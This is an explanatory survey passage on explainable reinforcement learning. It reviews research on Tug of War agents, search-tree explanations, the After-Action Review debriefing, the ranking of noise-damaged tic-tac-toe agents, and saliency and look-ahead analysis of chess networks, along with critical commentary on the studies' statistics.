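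Anderson and colleagues caution that their results might not hold in a full strategy game. Four attacks already produced 24 bars, each with five saliency maps, and a game with hundreds of options would need a way to choose what to show. They also note that 14 decisions may have been too few for people to learn the agent's habits, and eight minutes per decision may have been too short.

The participants were also unusually experienced with strategy games. Among people who saw neither display, those with such experience tended to give better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation was −0.02 with bars alone and −0.19 with both displays. Perhaps the bars supplied information that experienced players could otherwise work out for themselves. However, only five people who saw neither display lacked that experience, so a few unusual answers could have produced the pattern.

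The researchers recommend giving explanations on demand, so that people can ask for more detail when a choice puzzles them and skip it when the choice is obvious. They did not test such a system in this study.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues suggested in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021) that people had struggled to form a coherent mental model because the agent had no coherent model itself. The agent was model-free, but so was Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, which still formed plans, so knowing that an agent is model-free isn't enough to tell what there is to explain. The experiment can't test the suggestion because everyone watched the same agent. For their next studies, Dodge and colleagues built an agent that searches through predicted future states, and a game in which it faces a second player.

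## Tug of War: finding an agent's faults when an opponent fights back

Tug of War is a two-player strategy game that researchers at Oregon State University built with StarCraft II. Unlike Pac-Man's ghosts or the tanks in Four Towers, the agent's opponent chooses its own moves and wins only if the agent loses. The researchers used the game to look for faults in their agents, first by reading the explanations themselves and later by asking people with no training in AI to read them.

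### Two lanes and four bases

The map has a top lane and a bottom lane. One player has a base at the left end of each lane, and the other has a base at each right end. The game runs in 30-second waves. Before each wave, both players pick a lane and buy buildings for it, without seeing what the other is buying. From then on, each building produces one fighting unit per wave. Players can't control the units, which march towards the enemy base and attack anything in their way.

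Each of the three unit types beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) lists the prices in minerals, the game's currency.

| Unit | Price of one building | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine | 50 | Immortal | Baneling |
| Baneling | 75 | Marine | Immortal |
| Immortal | 200 | Baneling | Marine |

A player who destroys either enemy base wins immediately. If all four bases survive for 40 waves, the player who owns the base with the lowest health loses.

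Lin and colleagues describe a fixed income per wave in their main text, but in their appendix and the later papers, players can buy more income. In the later versions, each player receives 100 minerals per wave, plus 75 for each pylon, an expensive building that only raises income. Each player can have up to three pylons, so income can reach 325. While a player saves for a pylon, their lanes are easier to attack.

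The agent receives a reward only at the end of the game, 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Lin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9999, which reduces a reward 40 waves away by only 0.4%, so a Q-value in this game is almost the same as the probability of winning. The number of actions depends on the player's savings. At the prices above, a player with 1,500 minerals can choose among more than 2,000 purchases, not counting pylons. Nobody could read a chart of that many Q-values, so every explanation in Tug of War has to compare a few selected actions.

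### Seventeen predictions or 131

Lin and colleagues tested two embedded self-prediction (ESP) agents, which calculate their Q-values from named predictions about the future, as in Lunar Lander. The smaller agent makes 17 predictions:

- how much damage each of the three unit types will do to each of the four bases (12 predictions)
- which base will have the lowest health at the end (4)
- whether the game will last all 40 waves (1)

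The larger agent makes 131 predictions. The additional ones cover future income, the number of units each side will produce, where the surviving units will be, and how much damage each type of unit will do to the others.

Both agents trained against one fixed opponent, a reasonably strong agent that had learned by playing against a pool of other agents. Over ten training runs, the 17-feature agent consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100%, with more stable results than the 131-feature agent.

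For comparison, the researchers trained the same two kinds of ordinary DQN agent as in Lunar Lander. The one with the ESP agent's two-stage network consistently failed to learn the game when only 17 numbers passed between the stages. With 131 numbers it learned, though more slowly than the ESP agent. Lin and colleagues suggest that 17 numbers were too narrow a bottleneck.

That can't be the whole reason, because the successful ESP agent had the same bottleneck. The ESP agent may have succeeded because it also learned from the damage to the bases after every wave, whereas the DQN agent learned only from the final result. Making an agent act on named predictions did not noticeably harm its performance in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, and it may have helped in Tug of War.

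### A sensible defence

In the first of two published decisions, enemy immortals were threatening the agent's top base, and the agent had too few marines there to stop them. It bought four marine buildings and one baneling building for the top lane. The researchers compared this with buying ten marine buildings and one baneling building for the bottom lane, which was the most it could afford there.

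The agent predicted that immortals would do almost no damage to its top base after the first purchase, and 80% damage after the second. The researchers divided the value gap among the 17 predictions, using the same method as for Cart Pole, and this difference contributed the most. Marines beat immortals, so both the choice and the reason are consistent with the rules.

At the prices above, the agent spent 275 minerals, while the alternative would have cost 575, so the agent kept more than half its money during an attack. The comparison doesn't explain why. To find out, a reader would have to compare the agent's choice with a larger purchase in the top lane.

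In one example, the 131-feature agent preferred eight marine buildings to five baneling buildings in the bottom lane, where enemy immortals were advancing. The main reason was again the damage that the immortals would otherwise do to the base. The agent's extra predictions let the researchers check that it had learned which units beat which. It expected marines to do heavy damage to immortals, and banelings to do heavy damage to marines.

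They also revealed that the agent mistakenly predicted negative numbers of surviving units. Lin and colleagues suggest changing the network so that it can't output negative numbers. They needed 11 groups of charts to display all the features, and say the minimal sufficient explanation is critical for understanding such a display quickly.

### One building against a large attack

The other published decision lost the agent the game. The agent was playing an opponent it had not trained against, and a large enemy force was attacking in the bottom lane. The agent had 1,500 minerals, enough to defend itself, but bought only one baneling building in that lane. The enemy then destroyed the agent's bottom base.

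Lin and colleagues compared this purchase with two marine buildings and four baneling buildings in the same lane, which would have cost 400 minerals at the prices above. The predicted damage from the agent's own banelings in the top lane contributed most to its preference. They interpret this preference as a plan to save minerals for more banelings there.

The agent had accounted for the danger but given it too little weight. One of the bars counted in favour of the larger purchase because it would protect the bottom base, but the expected gains in the top lane outweighed that protection. A list of Q-values would have shown only that the agent ranked the two purchases wrongly.

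After further analysis, Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent's usual opponent had probably never beaten it with such an attack during training. An ESP agent predicts what will happen against the opponent it knows, so its predictions can be wrong against a different one. The researchers recommend training against more varied opponents.

They don't report retraining the agent, so their diagnosis is still a hypothesis. Another example in their appendix, also against an unfamiliar opponent, suggests that the problem may be wider. When the agent's top base was down to about 35% health, it preferred two baneling buildings in the bottom lane to one immortal building in the top lane, although it predicted that the immortals would reduce the damage to that base. It lost the base two waves later. The agent neglected the bottom lane in one game and the top lane in the other, so inexperience with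 attacks in one lane can't explain both losses, but a general habit of overvaluing its own attacks could.

### Showing the opponent's replies

The ESP agent's predictions summarise the rest of the game, so its explanations don't say which enemy move will cause the damage. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, studied an agent that considers particular enemy moves before it acts. It has three learned parts:

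1. An action ranker estimates how good each possible purchase is.
2. A transition model predicts the state at the next wave from the current state and both players' purchases.
3. A state evaluator estimates the probability of winning from a given state.

Before each wave, the agent builds a search tree. It keeps the 20 purchases that the ranker rates highest, and for each of these it considers the opponent's ten most promising purchases. This gives 200 predicted states. From each state, it looks another wave ahead, considering five purchases of its own and three opponent purchases for each, which gives 3,000 final states, or leaves. The evaluator gives each leaf a value.

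The agent then works backwards by minimax, which assumes that the opponent always chooses the purchase that is worst for the agent. The table shows the method for a tree that looks one wave ahead, with invented probabilities of winning.

| Agent's purchase | Enemy buys in the top lane | Enemy buys in the bottom lane | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marines in the top lane | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
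| Marines in the bottom lane | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The agent chooses the bottom lane, where it has at least a 0.55 chance of winning. A value gap of 0.15 would show only how strongly it prefers that choice. The tree also shows why, since the enemy could respond to marines in the top lane by buying in the bottom lane. The calculation is cautious because it lets the enemy respond to the agent's purchase, which a real opponent wouldn't see until both players had chosen.

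The evaluator uses reward decomposition, which worked in Cliffworld, to split the agent's probability of winning. A game can end in eight ways, because any of the four bases can fall or have the lowest health after 40 waves. The evaluator gives a probability for each ending, and the agent's chance of winning is the sum of the four in which an enemy base falls or has the lowest health.

The tree is a faithful explanation because it contains the steps the agent took to reach its decision. But a neural network produces each step, and the tree doesn't explain the network's output. In a study by Dodge and colleagues, one participant asked about the probabilities, "Where does the % come from?"

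### Impossible futures

A person who can't follow 3,000 possible futures can still check whether one of them breaks the rules. Lam and colleagues tested this idea with three of the system's main developers and two designers of the agent and its training. The five participants spent about four hours examining 13 games the agent had lost.

The group first chose which decisions to examine. Early waves were not useful, because nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. The group looked instead at moments just before the estimate dropped sharply, and at decisions where the estimate differed noticeably between purchases. The second criterion is close to the one HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips of Pac-Man. At each chosen moment, the display first showed only the line of play the agent rated best for both sides, and the group could open others to compare.

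| What the agent predicted | Why it is wrong | Part at fault |
|---|---|---|
| A badly damaged base would have more health one wave later | Damage is permanent | Transition model |
| The number of marines in the bottom lane would depend on which units the players bought in the top lane | The lanes don't affect each other | Transition model |
| The enemy would have two immortals | It had no building to produce them | Transition model |
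| The agent might still win after losing a base | The game would already be over | Evaluator or search procedure |
| One plan would destroy the enemy's top base, and an almost identical plan the bottom base | Such a small change should not have this effect | Evaluator |

None of these mistakes has to lead to a bad purchase, so a person who watched only the agent's actions could miss them.

Most of the faults were easy to describe as general rules, so a program could look for more of them. The group wrote a script to find bases that regained health and ran it on every search tree from six lost games. In four of the games, the agent had predicted such a recovery shortly before it lost. Some predicted increases were more than 10% of the base's health, enough to affect a decision in a close game.

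This doesn't show that the mistake caused the losses. Lam and colleagues report no such count for games the agent won, where the same error may have been just as common. They also did not test whether correcting the prediction would have changed the agent's purchases. The five people had built the system, so they were well placed to recognise a mistake, and their success is little evidence that anyone else could use the display.

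### A military debriefing for an AI agent

The same research group found that an explanation alone gave people too little guidance. In their overview of the project, Dodge and colleagues write that participants had to invent their own method for working out how the agent behaved. The researchers therefore adapted the After-Action Review, a debriefing procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s for training exercises. Hospitals and fire services have since adopted versions of it.

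After-Action Review for AI has seven steps. A facilitator runs the session, and an assessor judges the agent. They repeat steps 3 to 6 for every decision, or group of decisions, under review.

| Step | What happens | Example from the studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The facilitator defines the rules | A tutorial on the game and the display |
| 2 | The facilitator explains the agent's objective | To destroy an enemy base |
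| 3 | They review what was supposed to happen | "What do you think should happen in the next round(s)?" |
| 4 | The assessor identifies what happened | A short description of the purchases and the fighting |
| 5 | The assessor examines why it happened | The assessor gives a reason and studies the agent's explanation |
| 6 | The assessor draws a lesson from this decision | What to change in the agent's decision |
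| 7 | The assessor draws lessons from all the decisions | A final questionnaire |

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues first tried the procedure with 11 students, who answered the questions while looking at search trees on paper. Several said the procedure kept their thinking organised, but some read too much into the trees. One was certain the agent had a long-term plan to destroy a particular base, although the agent looked only two waves ahead.

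### Ten known faults

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment that tested whether the procedure helps. The 65 participants had each played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, but none had taken a class in AI or machine learning. The researchers assigned 33 of them to the review procedure and 32 to a comparison group by coin toss.

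All participants watched the same game, knowing the agent would lose. The game paused at waves 8 and 15. Each time, they predicted the agent's next purchase, watched what it did, and then searched its explanation for problems. They saw the same part of the search tree, with the agent's two best purchases, the middle one and the two worst.

| | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| After watching the agent's decision | Described what happened and why, and what they would change | Described what happened |
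| For each problem they found | Marked it and answered the same three questions | Marked it, rated its severity and described it |
| Labels for problems | Optional | Not available |
| Order of work | Finished one row of the tree before starting another | Moved freely between rows |

The display contained ten known faults, five at each pause. All ten had occurred naturally in the agent's predictions, but people rarely noticed the subtler ones in early trials, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. For example, they changed one prediction to show 21 marines in a lane that had only four buildings to produce them.

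Participants could earn two points for each fault, one for marking the right place and one for describing it correctly. The researchers then calculated two scores:

recall = points earned / (2 × 10 faults)

precision = points earned / (2 × number of reports)

A participant who fully identified two faults and submitted 13 reports would earn four points. Their recall would be 4/20 (20%) and their precision 4/26 (about 15%).

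| | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Average precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The evidence is strong for reports and recall (p < 0.0001 for both) but much weaker for precision (p = 0.046). For each of the ten faults, more people found it in the review group than in the comparison group.

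Precision was low in both groups partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They told participants to report anything they thought was a problem, but gave credit only for the ten known faults. If a participant reported the same fault twice, or found a real problem not on the list, precision went down.

### Almost six times as likely?

The odds of finding any particular fault were 5.889 times as high for people who used the review. Khanna and colleagues describe these people as almost six times as likely to find a fault, but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10% chance, for example, means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 5.889 gives a chance of about 40%, which is four times as high. Average recall, which also gives credit for partly correct reports, was about 2.9 times as high in the review group. This is a large improvement,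 but people who used the review still missed most of the faults.

The recall figures also probably overestimate how many faults people would find in an unaltered agent, because the researchers exaggerated every fault but one. The fault they left at its natural size, a single missing marine in a lane where nothing should have changed, was the only one that nobody in the comparison group found. Both groups saw the same exaggerated faults, so the comparison between them is fair.

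### How much came from the procedure?

Both groups saw the same explanation, so the difference between them must come from the procedure. The experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped. The review group answered more questions, searched in a fixed order and could label what they found. They also spent significantly longer on both decisions, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. A comparison group that had to search for just as long would help separate the effect of time from that of the procedure. Predicting the agent's purchase can't account for the difference, because both groups did it. Dodge and colleagues confirm in their overview that they never tested the effect of the prediction step separately.

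The scores suggest that the procedure mainly made people report more. The review group submitted about 2.1 times as many reports, with about 1.5 times the precision. If the procedure had only encouraged people to report everything they saw, precision would probably have fallen.

Labels may also have helped. Participants tended to score higher if their labels referred to the agent's reasoning, such as "bad prediction" (correlation 0.54), or to counting (0.50). But people who understood the agent better may have written better labels, and the researchers didn't test the procedure without labelling.

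The extra work did not lead to significantly higher ratings of mental demand or effort on the NASA Task Load Index. However, 14 of the 65 participants didn't complete that questionnaire.

Khanna and colleagues had no group without an explanation, so the experiment can't measure how much the explanation itself contributed. Such a group would almost certainly have failed, because the faults were in the predicted states and outcomes, which only the explanation showed. With the explanation, the procedure affected how many faults people found.

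An earlier experiment by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues varied the explanation instead. All 22 participants followed the review procedure and watched the same agent. Half could explore its search tree, while the others saw only the current state and a value for each purchase, which is all a model-free agent could have shown. The researchers counted the participants' comments that drew on the explanation, and some comments fell into more than one category.

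| Comments based on the explanation | Values only | Search tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Reports of a fault or confusion | 4 | 9 |

People's reports also differed in kind depending on the explanation they saw. Those who saw only values disagreed with the agent's strategy, for instance by asking why it had not spent all its minerals. Those who saw the tree also noticed when particular predictions turned out wrong.

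This evidence is weaker than the later experiment's. Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one such comment, compared with five of the 11 without it. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. A fuller explanation also gives people more to comment on. The researchers did not check the reports against a list of known faults, so the counts don't show whether the tree helped people find more real faults.

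Many participants also made little use of the tree. Of the 21 whose screen recordings the researchers could analyse, ten (five in each group) only moved around the explanation and zoomed in. Among the 15 who rated their workload, people with the tree rated mental demand lower (a median of 11, compared with 14.5) but frustration higher (9, compared with 3).

Neither experiment varied both the explanation and the procedure. An experiment with four groups could show whether the procedure helps as much with a simple list of values as with a tree.

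### Whole games and teammates

In both experiments, the researchers chose which decisions people would examine. Someone reviewing a new loss would first have to find the important decisions, as Lam and colleagues' group did. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extended the review to include this step in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* (2021). Their tool guides a person through the review at three levels: the whole game, a single decision and the explanation of that decision. They illustrate it with a scenario in which someone works out why a Tug of War agent lost.

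Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have applied the same kind of debriefing to agents that work with people. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024), a person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in Minecraft. One version of the agent can collect materials but can't place blocks, so it has to cooperate with the person. The review is meant to help players understand their teammate well enough to work better with it next time, whereas Tug of War participants judged an agent from the outside.

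After the task, the person can replay it on video from their own viewpoint, the agent's viewpoint, or from above. They can also ask GPT-4, a large language model, questions in a chat. The model bases its answers on a log of what the agent observed and did, and on notes about how the agent works. For an agent that follows a decision tree, the log also records which branch it took at each event.

Letting people ask their own questions avoids a problem with the Tug of War display, where the researchers had to decide in advance which purchases to show. But the language model retells the log in its own words, so its answer may be wrong even when the log is correct. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a language model explained a robot's behaviour from its log files. Its explanations were clear but not consistently accurate.

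## Small board games and chess: ranking flawed agents and explaining moves

People reviewing a lost game of Tug of War looked for faults in one agent. Choosing between several agents is a different problem, because all of them may have faults and the best may be only slightly better than the next. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, using an enlarged game of tic-tac-toe. The board is small enough for a chart to show the agent's score for every possible move. Such a chart would have been unreadable for Tug of War.

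### Four in a row on 36 squares

The board has nine columns and four rows. Two players, X and O, take turns filling a square, and the first to get four in a row wins. Researchers call games like this MNK games, after the two board dimensions, M and N, and the length of the winning line, K. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is 3-3-3, and this version is 9-4-4.

Before each move, the agent's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for every square. The agent then gives each square a score:

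score = probability of winning − probability of losing

A square with a 50% chance of winning, 30% of losing and 20% of drawing scores 0.2. The value gap between two moves is the difference between their scores.

The network learned these chances from random play. For each legal move in a training position, a program finished the game ten times with random moves and counted the results. Dodge (2022) notes in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* that ten games give only a noisy estimate. If the true chance of winning is 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, although the network can average out some of this noise over many positions.

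Random play is also a poor model of a competent opponent. If O needs one more square to win and 30 squares are empty, a competent opponent takes the winning square, but a random one has only a 1 in 30 chance of picking it. A network trained on random play will therefore probably undervalue blocking moves. One participant noticed agents giving low scores to obvious defensive moves, though damage to those agents' networks could also explain this.

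The agent usually takes one of its highest-scoring squares, but its choice is slightly random, so two games between the same agents can go differently.

### Damaged copies of one agent

To compare people's rankings with a correct answer, Dodge and colleagues needed agents of known and different quality. They borrowed an idea from software engineering called mutation testing, in which programmers put small errors into a program to see whether their tests catch them. The researchers made each "mutant" agent in three steps:

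1. Copy the trained network.
2. Choose one of its layers.
3. Add a random number to every weight in that layer. These numbers average zero, and their spread sets the amount of damage.

The researchers damaged each of six layers by four different amounts, producing 24 mutants with no further training. They kept five of these and the original, then ran a tournament in which every pair played 1,000 games.

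| True rank | Spread of the added noise | Wins in 5,000 tournament games | Wins against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | None | 4,470 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3,811 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2,712 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 2,017 | 73.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1,474 | 81.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 503 | 48.0% |

The ranking comes from the tournament, because the amount of noise alone doesn't determine how well a mutant plays. The last three had the same amount of noise in different layers. The ranking also depends on the opponents. The fifth agent beat a random player more often than the fourth did, and the third beat the fourth in only 526 of their 1,000 games. The third ranked higher because it did much better than the fourth against three of the other four agents.

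### Measuring an explanation by a ranking

In the ranking task, a person watches the agents play, studies their explanations and puts them in order from best to worst. The score is the total distance between the person's ranking and the true one:

ranking loss = Σ |rank given − true rank|

Swapping two neighbouring agents gives a loss of 2, a random order gives about 11.7 on average, and reversing all six gives 18. This gives a finer measure than asking which of two agents is better, which people get right half the time by guessing.

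Dodge and colleagues used the task to measure what they call explanation resolution, by analogy with a microscope. An explanation has high resolution if people who use it can distinguish agents that differ only slightly. The researchers offered three charts that arrange the same scores differently.

| Chart | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Scores Through Time | A column for each decision, showing the scores of all 36 squares |
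| Scores On the Board | A small chart for each square, showing how its score changed during the game |
| Scores Best to Worst | The 36 scores for each decision, sorted from highest to lowest |

Ten people took part, one at a time, with two hours for the task. They chose which agents played and which chart to look at, and after each game they answered questions from After-Action Review for AI.

Two people ranked all six agents correctly, and the average loss was about 4. Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven placed the worst, but only three placed the third agent correctly and three the fourth, as we would expect given how close those two agents' results were.

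The study doesn't show how much the charts contributed, because nobody ranked the agents without them. Dodge and colleagues calculated a loss for each combination of charts that people favoured, such as 3.5 for the four people who mainly used Scores Through Time, but they present this only as a demonstration of the method. Most of the other groups contained one person.

The number of games people watched may have mattered more. Four people watched many games quickly and had an average loss of 2, compared with 5.6 for five people who studied fewer games closely. Both perfect rankings came from the quick watchers. One of them watched 34 games and saw the best agent lose to the worst, but also saw it beat the worst four more times. Someone who saw the best agent play only once, and lose, ranked it third.

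The charts seem to have helped with finer distinctions. The other person with a perfect ranking put the third agent above the fourth because its decisions in the charts "made a lot of sense". Another participant ran games with several agents side by side against the same opponent, two moves at a time. This person first thought that a steep slope in Scores Best to Worst meant a good agent, but dropped the idea after comparing the agents later in the game. These are individual cases, and a controlled test of whether the charts helped would need to give different people different charts.

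Mutants are easy to make, but their faults come from random noise. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that real training may produce more systematic faults, which could be easier or harder to notice.

### Partial credit for near misses

Ranking tests how well a person judges whole agents. To test their understanding of one decision, researchers can ask them to predict a move, but few people will name the exact square out of 36, so right-or-wrong scoring gives almost everyone zero.

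Koujalgi and colleagues use the agent's own values to give partial credit, as in their reanalysis of the Four Towers data. Suppose an agent values three moves at 0.62, 0.60 and 0.05 and plays the first.

| Predicted move | Agent's value | Right-or-wrong score | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0 | 0.57 | 2 |

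Someone who predicts the second move scores zero under right-or-wrong scoring, but loses only 0.02 in value. The agent gave the two moves almost equal values, so this person may have understood its reasoning well. Loss in rank also separates predicting the second move from predicting the third, but makes the third look only twice as bad. It works better when an agent's values have no clear scale.

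The partial credit measures how well a person understands the agent rather than the game. If a damaged agent overvalues a terrible move, a person who predicts that move loses little credit.

Koujalgi and colleagues tested these measures with 86 people and the 9-4-4 game. Eight groups saw none, one, two or all three of the charts, and each person tried to predict the same four moves by one agent. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. When the predictions were scored as right or wrong, the groups did not differ significantly.

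Loss in rank differed between the groups at the first move. People who saw both Scores On the Board and Scores Best to Worst chose squares that were on average 15.4 places below the agent's choice. The average was 10.6 for people with no chart and 5.1 for those with only Scores Through Time. The result is barely significant (p = 0.042), and the researchers ran several tests, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, people can do worse with two charts than with no chart.

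Neither measure separated the groups in the Four Towers data. The researchers also combined each group's predictions into a ranked list of votes and compared it with the agent's ranking. The group with both saliency maps and reward bars was best or tied for best at 10 of the 14 decision points, compared with 7 or 8 for the other groups. The many ties make this weak evidence of a difference.

As in Four Towers, partial credit couldn't separate people who gave the same answer. At the second move in the 9-4-4 game, 61.6% of people chose the same square, which was among the agent's top four but not its choice. They were all wrong under right-or-wrong scoring and all nearly right under partial credit. At the fourth move, the agent could win immediately, and almost everyone saw it. Koujalgi and colleagues argue that a scoring method shouldn't try to remove agreement of this kind.

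The agent chooses its moves partly at random, which causes a further problem. If it happens to play the move worth 0.60, a person who predicted its favourite, worth 0.62, has a loss of −0.02. Later researchers ignored the minus sign and counted this as an error of 0.02, which slightly penalises the person for the agent's random choice.

### When a better display made predictions worse

Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, compared two versions of the 9-4-4 display. The team that developed it had reviewed the original version with GenderMag, a method for finding places where software doesn't suit some people's ways of solving problems. The team then made 13 changes, nine of them to the explanations. Two stood out in people's comments:

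- Pointing at a score showed the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing.
- A new list, Top 5 Moves, showed the five squares that the agent had rated highest at its previous move.

None of the 69 participants had taken a course in AI. Thirty-four used the original version and 35 used the redesigned one. Everyone watched the same three games, made 17 predictions and wrote comments on the agent's behaviour.

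The researchers scored these comments to measure each person's mental model. A person earned 15 points for noticing that the agent ignored its opponent's moves and lost 15 for saying it was learning. The average score was 129.06 with the redesigned version and 109.12 with the original (p = 0.049).

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the test was one-sided and didn't allow for the possibility that the redesign did harm. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.098. People also earned points each time they mentioned a correct idea, so they could score higher by writing more, without understanding more. The 27 people who mentioned either of the two popular changes scored higher than the eight who mentioned neither (143.67 against 79.75), but that may be because they were more engaged.

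The comments do suggest what people learned. Those with the redesigned version had about four times the odds of saying the agent picked high-scoring squares, and 4.56 times the odds of saying it ignored its opponent. They were also less likely to call its behaviour random.

Their predictions were no better with the redesigned version and may have been worse. The average loss in value was 0.126, compared with 0.113 for the original (p = 0.089). As in the MiniGrid study of policy updates, the test seems to treat each person's answers as independent of one another, so this modest evidence of harm is probably overstated.

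A likely explanation is that the Top 5 Moves list described the position before the agent's last move, and the opponent had moved since then. The list was still a good guide to the agent's next move if the opponent's reply changed little, but it was out of date if the reply created a new threat or opportunity. At the ninth move of the first game, the agent chose a square that was not on the list. Of the 34 people with the original display, 20 predicted it, compared with 8 of the 35 with the redesigned one.

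The list was faithful to the agent's previous decision because it showed what the agent had computed, but people mistakenly applied it to the next decision. An explanation of one move can become misleading as soon as the opponent replies.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) returned to these predictions in *Loss in Value* to see what partial credit added. The partial-credit measure, loss in value, showed visible differences between the two versions at six of the 17 predictions, while right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference at only one. The redesign helped at three of the six, where the old list was still useful, and hurt at the other three.

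The researchers identified these differences by looking at charts and did not test each prediction separately for significance. Their comparison may also underestimate how well right-or-wrong scoring reveals differences. They say the difference on the ninth move of the first game did not show up under this scoring, yet the earlier counts of 20 out of 34 and 8 out of 35 are clearly different even without partial credit.

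The follow-up also grouped participants by how they solved problems. The redesign was mainly for those who preferred to gather plenty of information and avoid risks with unfamiliar technology. It raised the average score of their written descriptions from 112.83 to 141.10, but its effect on their predictions varied from move to move. At one move it seemed to worsen only this group's predictions, and at another it improved theirs but made no difference to the others'. These comparisons split already small groups, so they are useful mainly for finding moments where a display needs more work.

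### Which pieces matter to a chess move?

A chart of scores shows how an agent compares moves, but not which features of the position led to those scores. In chess, one way to find out is to remove a piece and see how the scores change. But a large change doesn't necessarily explain why the agent chose a particular move. Removing a queen may make every move much worse without affecting which is best.

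Puri, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a saliency map that looks for pieces that matter to the chosen move specifically. Their method first turns the Q-values of all legal moves into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over all moves b

It then removes a piece, which turns the position s into s′, and measures two things. The first is how much the share of the chosen move â falls:

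Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If removing the queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same, so Δp is zero and the queen stays dark on the map.

The second measure checks whether the removal mainly affected the chosen move or also rearranged the others. The method leaves out the chosen move, rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, and calculates D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old shares. D is zero if the other moves keep the same proportions and grows as those proportions change. The method turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

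K = 1 / (1 + D)

The piece's saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are high:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three moves have shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the player chooses the first. Removing either of two pieces lowers that move's share to 0.20, so Δp is 0.40 in both cases.

| Piece removed | New shares | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 1 | 0.57 |
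| Rook | 0.20, 0.08, 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Removing the bishop leaves the ratio between the other two moves at three to one, so the bishop matters only to the chosen move. Removing the rook makes the third move much more attractive, which accounts for part of the fall in the chosen move's share, so the rook scores lower.

Puri, Gupta and colleagues tested the method on chess puzzles, using values from the chess engine Stockfish. Strong players had marked the pieces that mattered to each solution, and the method's saliency maps matched those marks better than maps from older methods did. In a separate study, chess players solved puzzles more accurately with these maps than with the older maps or with none.

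This is a practical benefit that the saliency maps for Pac-Man didn't clearly provide. But a map that highlights the pieces involved in the right answer is also a hint, so solving the puzzle doesn't show that the player understood the engine. Agreement with experts is also only indirect evidence that a map is faithful to the engine, because the engine could choose the same move for different reasons than an expert would.

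The result also depends on the units of the Q-values. Measuring them in hundredths of a pawn instead of whole pawns makes every gap 100 times larger and brings the best move's share much closer to 1, which can change the maps even though the engine's preferences are the same. The method also compares the chosen move with all the others together, so it doesn't explain why the player preferred it to one particular alternative.

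### Looking past the opponent's reply

A saliency map can highlight an enemy piece without showing what the player predicts that piece will do. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for such predictions inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through future positions, but the paper studies the network alone, which proposes a move without that search.

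The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as the Sokoban network does for its board. This let the researchers probe and intervene on individual squares. They chose puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker one could not, with solutions of at least three steps: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

In one experiment, researchers changed the position slightly so that the original solution no longer worked. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original run. For most squares, this had little effect on the network's choice of move, but it disrupted that choice much more at the square where the player's next move would land, even though that move was still two turns away.

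Attention heads are parts of the network that let one square draw on the activations of another. The researchers also found a head that passes information from the destination of the later move back to the destination of the first. Disabling it made the network much less likely to find the right first move in these puzzles. A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, far better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

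The player's next move often makes sense only if the opponent answers the first move in a certain way, for instance by recapturing a piece. A network that has worked out this next move has therefore accounted for the likely reply, at least indirectly. The tic-tac-toe agent, by contrast, learned its scores from games in which the opponent moved at random.

The 92% figure applies to positions where the network found a single best line of play. The opponent's reply is easiest to anticipate in these positions, so the result doesn't show how the network handles several good replies. It also doesn't show that the network searches systematically through alternatives, the way the Tug of War agent did with its tree. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues describe their findings as an existence proof that a network can learn to look ahead.

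Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to longer lines. He found signs that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and can consider more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position, so an explanation of its planning in one puzzle may not apply to another.

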